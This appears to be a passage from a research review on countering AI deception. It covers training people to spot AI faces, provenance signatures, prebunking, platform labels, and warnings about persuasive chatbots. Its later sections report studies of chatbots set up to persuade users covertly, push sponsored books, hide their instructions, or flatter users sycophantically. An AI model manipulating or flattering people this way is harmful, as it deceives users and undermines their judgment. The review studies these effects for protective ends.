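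Dawel, George and colleagues published *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* in June 2026. They had 45 people at the Australian National University rate about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They told participants which faces were AI-generated but left them to work out how the six qualities differed between AI and human faces.

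Dawel, Mah and colleagues tested participants before and after training, using faces that weren't in the training. In one test, participants saw two real faces and one AI face and had to pick the AI face. *People can learn to spot AI faces* reports that average accuracy rose from 40%, a little better than guessing, to 80%, and that everybody improved. A separate group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice on the test as the explanation.

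A Canadian laboratory repeated the experiment, and the training also worked online. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* (MacLaurin, 2026) reports a gain of nearly 30% in the Canadian experiment after less than an hour of training.

Picking the one fake face out of three is easier than spotting a fake in daily life, because test-takers know that exactly one of the faces is fake. Someone looking at a dating profile sees a single photograph, which may be real or fake. The three-face test also can't measure false alarms in the usual way, because test-takers can't answer that all the faces are fake.

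The Australian study didn't test whether the skill lasts, but a British team has. Tina Seabrooke, who also re-examined the game about fake news, helped develop a 15-to-20-minute course called DISCERN-AI. Unlike the Australian training, it tells people directly which impressions are useful, which are misleading and which they should ignore. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 participants. People did worse than chance without the training and better than chance with it. Those who took a shortened version were still above chance 20 days later.

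The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) adds that the course increased correct detections and reduced false alarms, so people hadn't just become more suspicious. This is the best evidence so far that the skill can last for weeks. But a score of only 55% would count as "above chance" in a large enough group.

### Whether the skill carries over to newer generators

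Both face courses used images from older generators. The British team used StyleGAN2, which the chip company Nvidia released in 2020, and the Australian team used Nvidia's StyleGAN3, released in 2021. In each system, one program produces faces, another tries to tell them from photographs, and both improve by competing. Most popular image generators since 2022 instead start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that matches a written description.

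Dawel and colleagues argue that impressions may be a more durable guide than flaws, because generative AI inherently drifts toward the average. That's plausible, but a user of a modern generator can ask for a crooked nose and an awkward expression. A scammer can also produce a hundred faces and choose the least typical one. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says the team still needs to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators.

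*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which people were better at recognizing fake faces from older generators than from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. Across the studies the review covers, fakes became harder to recognize as they became more realistic and had fewer visible faults. A trained person could even do worse than an untrained one if a new generator produced unusually distinctive faces, because the training teaches people that distinctive faces are probably real.

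The analysts trained on images from newer generators (Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly), though only the 2024 versions. Their gain was much smaller than in the Australian study. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why, but they give no reason to expect training to double accuracy on today's images.

Researchers could answer this question fairly cheaply by training people on faces from one generator, testing them on faces from several newer ones, and testing them again after a month. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies published by the end of 2023 and found that no experiment included a follow-up.

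### People compared with machines

Software can examine every picture on a platform, so training the public makes sense only if people add something that software can't. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same material to people and machines. About 2,200 students each judged 200 photographs of faces, and another 1,900 judged 70 ten-second videos of people talking.

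| | Real items called real | Fakes called fake | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces: students | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Still faces: best algorithm | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Videos: students | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Videos: best algorithm | 14% | 83% | 49% |

A second algorithm got 79% of the still faces right, and another got 39% of the videos right. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that people benefit from cues in movement that software misses.

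That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show that people are generally better at judging video. The researchers chose image detectors known to work on faces from systems like StyleGAN2. For video, they left out detectors trained on the collection their clips came from, so that the test would be fair. The algorithms therefore had an easier task with the images than with the videos, and the results may reflect how familiar the fakes were more than whether they were still or moving. The videos were also mostly face swaps from a 2020 collection, which look different from scenes that a current generator creates from scratch.

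Detectors often perform poorly on unfamiliar material. Kamali and colleagues cite a test of leading open-source detectors on fake images that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Cropping, shrinking or compressing an image also makes detectors less accurate, and social media platforms do some of this automatically. According to Dawel and colleagues, converting an image to another file format is enough to fool some detectors.

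New generators therefore cause problems for both software and people, but software is much easier to retrain. In the British study, computer models that used the same cues as the human trainees reached 94% accuracy. Even if people can learn a cue, teaching it to a machine may be cheaper.

A sensible approach would be to have software screen large numbers of images and pass uncertain or important cases to trained people. This works only if the software doesn't raise too many false alarms. The best video detector in the student study called 86% of genuine videos fake, so human reviewers would have had to look at nearly everything. People can also use a good detector's predictions directly. Somoray and Miller describe an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which people's accuracy on videos rose from 66% to 73% when they saw a machine's prediction.

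People who check images for a living, such as journalists, content moderators and fraud investigators, need training most. They examine enough suspicious material to justify regular lessons, and their employers can replace the training examples when generators change.

### Signed records of where a picture came from

Another approach is to record where a picture came from instead of judging how it looks. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, publishes the main standard for these records, which users see under the name Content Credentials.

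When a compatible camera takes a picture, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It then uses a secret digital key to sign the hash, along with details such as the time and the device. Anyone can check that the signature is valid and that the picture still matches the hash. If someone crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a new signed entry that refers to the old one. Some AI generators also attach a record stating that the image is AI-generated.

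Unlike a detector, this system doesn't become less reliable as fakes become more realistic, because even a perfect fake lacks a valid signature from a news agency's camera.

But most pictures have no record, so the lack of one is almost no help in judging whether a picture is real. Many older cameras and phones can't create one, and people who want to deceive can use a generator that doesn't. A screenshot also doesn't keep the record, and many platforms remove it during upload or don't show it. When the Washington Post posted an AI-generated video with Content Credentials on eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users the video wasn't real, in a notice in its description.

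A valid signature shows which device or company signed the file, but not whether the scene was staged or the caption is true. Secure cameras can also have faults. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its image-signing service after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Hidden watermarks such as Google's SynthID solve part of the problem by making tiny changes to an image's pixels, so the mark can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. But SynthID identifies only images from generators that use it, and determined users can try to damage the mark. For now, records and watermarks are most useful to newsrooms and platforms, which can check them routinely, and to people who want to prove that their own pictures are genuine.

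### Why a good lesson may not suit everyone

A lesson that works in an experiment could still do little good for the public, because experiments contain far more fakes than most people meet. Somoray and Miller told participants that half the videos were deepfakes, and two-thirds of the images in the comparison of five lessons were fake. If only 10 of every 1,000 images a person saw were deceptive fakes, then at the average rates in that comparison, the lesson with examples would help the person catch seven of them instead of six. But the person would also reject about 198 genuine images instead of 159. The increase in false alarms could be due to chance, but even 159 would make the person's judgments far too unreliable to act on.

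AI-generated pictures are no longer rare, but most of them are advertisements, illustrations or jokes, so knowing that a picture is AI-generated doesn't show that someone is lying. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would miss deception that uses real photographs. A romance scammer can steal a stranger's pictures, for example, and an old photograph of a flood can circulate with a false date.

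Training also costs a lot compared with what it would likely save. Preventing all the AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 would justify at most 41 minutes of each American user's time, so a 20-minute course would have to prevent about half of those losses in a year to pay for itself. Most of the money was lost to investment scams, in which recognizing a fake face is only one of many chances to notice the deception.

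Context is often a better guide to whether an image is real than the image itself. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until it had completed safety inspections, which delayed 32 services. Training in recognizing fake images might have made staff more suspicious, but they would still have had to check the bridge. Because the harm came from the time this took, a camera at the bridge or a quicker inspection would have helped more than training.

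In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The people on the call were deepfakes, and the worker sent the criminals about $25 million. The criminals' first message had made the worker suspicious, but seeing familiar faces removed the doubt. Calling the chief financial officer on a known number, which also works against cloned voices, would have exposed the fraud.

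Some experimental evidence also supports using context. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 young adults in Singapore to judge videos of public figures and say which clues they had relied on. People who combined what they saw or heard with what they knew about the speaker tended to judge real videos more accurately, but combining clues made no significant difference for deepfakes. Participants chose their own clues, so the study can't show that teaching people to use context would help.

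A much shorter message might be enough for most people. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) argues that people should update their assumptions about AI faces instead of learning tricks to recognize them. Telling people that they can't reliably judge whether a picture is real by looking at it takes a few seconds, and the message doesn't go out of date when a new generator appears. It needs to come with advice on other ways to check, or people could start dismissing genuine pictures.

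### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes need different remedies because they humiliate and frighten the person they depict even when every viewer knows they are fake. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Federal prosecutors enforce this ban and won the first conviction under the law in 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The process depends on victims finding and reporting the images, and a picture can spread through a school in 48 hours. Civil liberties groups also worry that platforms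 will remove lawful material because the deadline leaves little time to check requests. The law covers publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making one and keeping it private. Schools can address that gap by teaching pupils not to make or share sexual deepfakes of one another, and how to get them removed. These lessons are also public training, but they are aimed at people who might do the harm and don't require anyone to recognize a fake.

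## Prebunking misleading content on social media

Many misleading posts contain no fake picture, so lessons in spotting AI-generated images don't help against them. Prebunking, also called inoculation, prepares people for such posts before they see them. It warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the misleading message, and refutes it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened germ.

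A prebunk can refute a single claim, such as that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. It can also expose a technique, such as frightening language, that works with many claims. AI makes techniques the more practical target, because a chatbot can write new claims faster than anyone can refute them.

### Nineteen seconds on Instagram

Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues ran a 19-second video as an advertisement on Instagram for six days in February 2025 (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). It reached 375,597 UK users aged 18 to 34. The video warned that posts can manipulate people's emotions and gave an invented example, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer."

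One to ten days later, the researchers put a one-question quiz in users' feeds. It showed a made-up headline and asked whether the headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma (presenting two options as if there were no others). They repeated the quiz after five months, probably with different people from the same groups.

| | Watched the video | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first quiz | 59.6% of 403 | 38.2% of 403 |
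| Correct after five months | 66.4% of 244 | 44.0% of 432 |
| Share of people reached who answered the follow-up | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The video group was 21 percentage points ahead at first and 22 points ahead five months later. The advertisement cost $8.25 per 1,000 showings, or about two cents for each person reached, excluding the cost of making the video. At the American minimum wage, a viewer's 19 seconds are worth nearly four cents.

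The comparison probably overstates the video's effect. The video group included only the 12% of users who watched at least half of it, while the control group included people who would have skipped it. People who sit through an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at recognizing it. The video group was also more than twice as likely to answer the quiz. Even if the video caused the whole gap, and did nothing for people who watched less than half, it raised recognition by an average of only about 2.6 points across everyone the advertisement reached.

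The quiz had no harmless headline either, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues randomly assigned viewers in an earlier field experiment on YouTube and found a smaller gain in recognition, about 5% to 10%, within a day (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022).

### Noticing manipulation while scrolling

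People can name a manipulation technique in a quiz more easily than they can notice it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which about 3,800 people scrolled through a simulated feed and could like or share posts. Partway through, some watched a 90-second prebunking video about emotional language, and others watched a control video.

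The prebunking video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when researchers had invented every post in the feed to test emotional manipulation, and the effect was small (0.16 standard deviations). The video did not reduce sharing when the feed also included invented posts that used other techniques, and it made no clear difference in two experiments with real tweets.

The real tweets were a harsh test because emotional tweets aren't necessarily manipulative. If someone shares a friend's sad news, that doesn't mean they failed to learn the lesson. But the video worked in a feed where the invented posts were clear examples of manipulation, and real feeds are far more varied.

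### Boosters against forgetting

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that measured how quickly the effects of prebunks fade. Some participants also received a booster, a second lesson eight or nine days after the first. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, but the rows are only roughly comparable because each experiment measured something different.

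| Prebunk | Immediately | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

A second "booster" video had the largest effect (0.44) when it reviewed how to recognize manipulative language. When it only repeated the warning about misinformation, the effect (0.26) was hardly larger than with no booster. People seem to need a reminder of what to look for more than another warning.

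The video's lasting effect is less certain than the table suggests, because Maertens and colleagues also conclude that, without a booster, the effects of videos and games stopped being statistically significant within two weeks.

The Instagram follow-up looks odd beside these results because its gap didn't shrink at all in five months. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember, but the video in the booster experiments also taught a single technique. A lasting difference between the kinds of people in the two Instagram groups would explain the steady gap better.

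### Political deepfakes and election rumors

Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) tested warnings about political deepfakes in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*. Participants received a warning as a text, as an interactive game, or not at all. They then saw a deepfake that supported or contradicted their political views. The warnings made the deepfake less credible to participants and made them more inclined to debunk deepfakes and look for more information.

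In *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, an article for the general public, Zhang says that both formats improve people's ability to spot deepfakes. But the experiment compared reactions only to deepfakes, so it can't show whether participants got better at detecting them or became more suspicious in general. The deepfakes also kept some of their influence, since participants agreed more with the false claim when the deepfake contradicted their views.

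AI can also write the prebunks. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,432 registered American voters, recruited in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The AI model GPT-4o produced material refuting rumors about either non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls. About nine in ten participants discussed their material with a chatbot, while the rest read an article. A control group received AI-written material on other voting topics. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumors and rated their agreement from 0 to 10.

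Agreement was 0.32 points lower in the prebunking group immediately afterward and 0.20 points lower in a follow-up after the election. These differences are small, given that Republicans started at an average of about 7 and Democrats at about 2.5. Articles did about as well as chatbots, but the article group had only 624 people, too few to detect a small difference. If the two are equally effective, there is little reason to pay for the chatbot.

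Agreement with rumors on the topic a participant's prebunk hadn't covered fell even more, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues see this as broader resistance to misinformation. The experiment tested only false rumors, so the drop could also mean that people became less willing to believe any report of a problem with an election, including a true one. The prebunks didn't make people cynical about elections. Confidence in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points before the election, though no clear difference remained afterward.

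### Whether people end up doubting true news

The main objection to prebunking and similar measures is that they may make people doubt everything. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook posts containing one of these measures, or none, then rated true and false statements on a four-point scale.

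Most of the measures reduced belief in false statements in the United States, and the fact-checks did so in Poland. In both countries, most measures also reduced belief in true statements. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from chance. Only the fact-checks in the United States made people better at telling true statements from false ones.

Even those fact-checks may do net harm. One that emphasized who had made a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and belief in true ones by 0.11. If doubting a true claim is as bad as believing a false one, that fact-check does more harm than good for anyone who sees more than about three true claims for every false one, and most people see far more.

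One week later, the American participants showed neither the benefit nor the harm, so a single message probably does little lasting damage. Constant warnings, however, could keep renewing the doubt. None of these measures was a prebunk with a weakened example, so the study is only indirect evidence about inoculation.

The more direct challenge comes from Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham, psychologists who reanalyzed research on two online prebunking games, Bad News and Go Viral!. In Bad News, players spread invented misinformation to win followers. Earlier evaluations had found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2023) measured players' ability to tell true headlines from fake ones separately from their overall tendency to call headlines true or false. When the true and fake headlines were comparable,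 the games didn't improve players' ability to tell them apart, but made players more inclined to call any headline false.

Seabrooke and colleagues, a team that includes both psychologists, later listed 14 experiments with Bad News. Among those with a reported effect size, players' ability to tell true news from false improved by at most 0.2 standard deviations in all but the Indian study, whose gain disappeared when the researchers swapped the headlines. The shift toward disbelief was as large as 1.4 standard deviations. Practice with feedback may help a little. In an experiment with 2,558 people, players who also did feedback exercises improved by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played the game didn't improve.

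A prebunk can also change what people choose to read without protecting them from the misleading content they still see. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning about fake experts on 3,007 Americans. The share who chose a reliable headline rose from 63.6% to 73.4% for climate change and from 57.3% to 61.3% for genetically modified food.

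Nearly all of this improvement came from people avoiding unreliable headlines, not from greater interest in reliable ones. Participants also found one accurate headline, about 90 Nobel laureates who say modified food is safe, less credible, possibly because they mistook the laureates for fake experts.

Everyone then read a misleading article about either climate change or modified food. Even people who had seen the warning held less accurate beliefs about their article's topic than people who had read the other article. The articles reduced accuracy about 40% less among people who had seen the warning, but that difference could be due to chance. The warning therefore didn't fully neutralize the misinformation, and the experiment doesn't establish whether it gave partial protection. Participants also only said what they would read, so their real choices might differ.

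### The reply from prebunking's defenders

The defenders' best evidence comes from Simchon and colleagues, who analyzed 33 experiments and found that both games and videos helped participants tell reliable from misleading content without making them more skeptical overall. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this analysis a direct rebuttal of the 2023 reanalysis, which covered only eight studies.

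Van der Linden, who helped create Bad News, co-authored the larger analysis, which is a reason for independent researchers to check its results but not to dismiss them. An older meta-analysis, cited in a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, is weaker support. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports "serious concerns" about that older work.

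The two sides probably disagree partly because they count different answers as correct. Many video experiments test whether people can tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, while the critics want people to tell true news from false. How frightening a headline is doesn't determine whether it is true, so someone can get better at the first task without getting better at the second. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and colleagues in which prebunking improved people's ability to tell true from false only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. Adding that reminder to a prebunk would take almost no effort.

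### The liar's dividend

General doubt also helps guilty people, who can more easily dismiss a real recording as fake when the public knows about deepfakes. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend."

*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals, and some then saw a statement in which the politician dismissed the story this way. These denials won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. However, the researchers ran the experiments before anyone could easily generate realistic clips, and a politician's claim that a video is fake is more plausible today.

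Warnings about deepfakes could make people more likely to believe a politician who falsely claims that a real recording is fake. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warnings made people more likely to think that real political videos were fake, without helping them detect manipulated ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether such warnings also make people more likely to accept a politician's false denial. Until someone does, a campaign about deepfakes should include genuine videos as well as fakes, and explain how journalists confirm that a recording is real.

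### Labels, ranking and takedowns

Platforms can act on a misleading post directly, so users don't have to remember what they were taught. Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. The labels were less effective for people who distrusted fact-checkers, but they still worked.

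When fact-checkers can't keep up, labeling some false headlines can make people more willing to share the unlabeled ones. In an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when there were no labels. When some false headlines had labels, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the labeled ones but 36.2% of the unlabeled ones, probably because they took the lack of a label as a sign of accuracy.

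How quickly a correction appears also matters. On X, users write corrections called Community Notes, which are shown once people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut later reposts by 46%, but cut reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

A label that only identifies content as AI-generated is less useful. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people believed headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. Such labels can therefore make people doubt accurate and false content alike, as a bad prebunk does. If a platform knows that a claim is false or a video is deceptive, the label should state that.

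Platforms can show a post to fewer people, without deleting it, by ranking it lower. During the 2024 American election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts lower in volunteers' feeds on X. After ten days, the volunteers felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. Turning off ranking altogether is not a safe alternative. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in 2020, the users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

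Takedowns ask less of users than any other protection, and they can work when a few accounts spread much of the misinformation. Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stefan McCabe and colleagues found that less misinformation circulated afterward, even among users who had followed the suspended accounts, although public interest in the election was also fading. David Broniatowski and colleagues found that Facebook deleted many posts and pages to remove vaccine misinformation, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content didn't fall. Takedowns also carry the greatest risk of silencing people who are telling the truth.

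All three measures depend on the platform's cooperation, which the platform can withdraw. Meta, for example, stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025. A charity or election office can still pay to advertise a prebunk, but it can't label posts or change how a platform ranks them.

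## Warning people about persuasive chatbots

Prebunking prepares people for misleading posts, but a chatbot can meet each objection with a new argument, so researchers have begun to test warnings designed for conversations. Short warnings have roughly halved the effect of chatbots that argue about politics. They have worked less well against chatbots that flatter their users or recommend products, and none of the trials measured whether the protection lasts.

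### How far a conversation moves people

In text chats, AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policies, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. By the same measure, ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had picked the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000.

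But these participants were paid to discuss a policy, and few people discuss policy with a chatbot in daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and gave it to 3,160 Americans for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, those users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Another group had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against them, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote, the two effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

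The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, which raised the share to 60%. If the whole effect came from those users, their opinions moved by about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of one open argument.

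The risk is greater when people consult a chatbot about something its owner wants to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored." With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four noticed any steering.

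### A 57-word warning about politics

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a 57-word warning that takes about 15 seconds to read. They told participants that chatbots make honest mistakes but can also have motives other than accuracy, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that a chatbot may present only one side of an issue.

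The two experiments included 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with the AI model GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The chatbot argued against the participant's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale. A randomly chosen group in each experiment saw the warning just before the conversation. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1%, with an uncertainty interval from 37% to 60%.

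The 48% figure makes the benefit sound larger than it was. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warning reduced opinion change by only 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points, so a 48% cut would be about four points. The two calculations give different weight to each topic, and opinions moved much further on some topics than on others. The 8.4-point average is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

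On the other hand, the warning may have stopped more than half of the real persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when a researcher asks again, even if no one has argued with them. Because the chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, some of this drift would look like persuasion, and a warning couldn't prevent it.

Trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. But the interval includes a fall of 2.4 points, slightly more than the warning's effect on political opinions, so a small loss of trust remains possible, though the experiments rule out a large one.

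The important part of the warning seems to be telling people that someone may be using the chatbot to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points among a third group, who saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal.

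The plain label failed because it gave people almost no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. That may help people who think they are talking to a human, but this experiment suggests it does little to protect those who already know it's an AI.

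Requiring campaigns to publish their chatbots' instructions would probably do more, though a dishonest campaign could publish false ones. The general warning avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing any particular chatbot's instructions. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which side the chatbot would argue for, but this had no detectable extra benefit.

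### Labels on chatbots that flatter

Many chatbots influence people in a different way, through sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with and flatter users whether or not that is warranted. This can do harm in a quarrel, for example, when a chatbot assures one person that the other is to blame. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again than people who talked to a less flattering one.

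Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, which made no detectable difference. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group's banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

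The table gives the effects of the two stronger labels in standard deviations. An effect of −0.10 would move a person from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 46th.

| | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
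| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the results in the first three rows are statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence on them, and so may give people a false sense of protection.

That conclusion looks right for people's willingness to repair the conflict. It is less certain for their belief that they had been in the right, because −0.08 and −0.09 are hardly smaller than the −0.11 for objectivity. Before the trial, the researchers decided to treat a label as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the belief about being in the right, they couldn't rule out improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The trial also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattery, so it can't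 show how much of the chatbot's influence the labels removed.

In the comparison with politics, part of the apparent conflict between the successful warning and the unsuccessful one may come from how precisely each team could measure. In the British experiment, a difference of 6.8 points equaled 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions varied about as much in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, their 2.1-point benefit was about 0.08 standard deviations, nearly the same as the labels' effect on people's belief that they had been in the right. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they asked for people's opinions both before and after the conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterward.

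### Opponents and allies

If the difference is real, the topic of conversation probably doesn't explain it, because warnings can fail in politics too when the chatbot agrees with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating Citizens against Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, in which warning labels failed to reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots cause in political discussions.

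A better explanation is that people respond differently to a warning depending on whether the chatbot seems to be an opponent or an ally. Someone told that a chatbot may be trying to change their mind can look for holes in its arguments, but someone told that it may be flattering them has less to resist, because it has only confirmed their belief that they were right. Neither of the stronger labels made people feel less understood and cared for. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

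The book experiment fits this explanation, because a shopping assistant also seems to be helping. Salvi and colleagues warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books "Sponsored." The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Promotion had raised that share by 34 percentage points compared with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but didn't promote them. The warning and labels together removed about 17% of that increase, compared with 48% in politics.

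People may also lower their opinion of a chatbot without becoming harder to influence. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adjusted its arguments using readings from participants' bodies. Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about this, but the direction in which their attitudes moved didn't change. They all learned about it halfway through the session, so boredom or fatigue could explain the lower ratings.

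### When the chatbot is right

A warning that makes people resist every chatbot will also stop them from learning from accurate ones. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade each participant of the economists' view while staying truthful.

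Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. Belief in the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale in this group, compared with 1.20 points among people who had read nothing, so the message reduced persuasion by 28%. Only 22.1% of those who read it gave up the misconception completely, compared with 34.4% of those who hadn't. Participants who read the message wrote more and argued back more rather than disengaging. That would be a good response to a manipulative chatbot, but this chatbot was correcting a misconception.

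A neutral notice that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect. Like the "AI-generated" label, it gave people no reason to think somebody was using the chatbot against them. The warnings that do reduce persuasion give people such a reason, and that suspicion may also make them reject good information.

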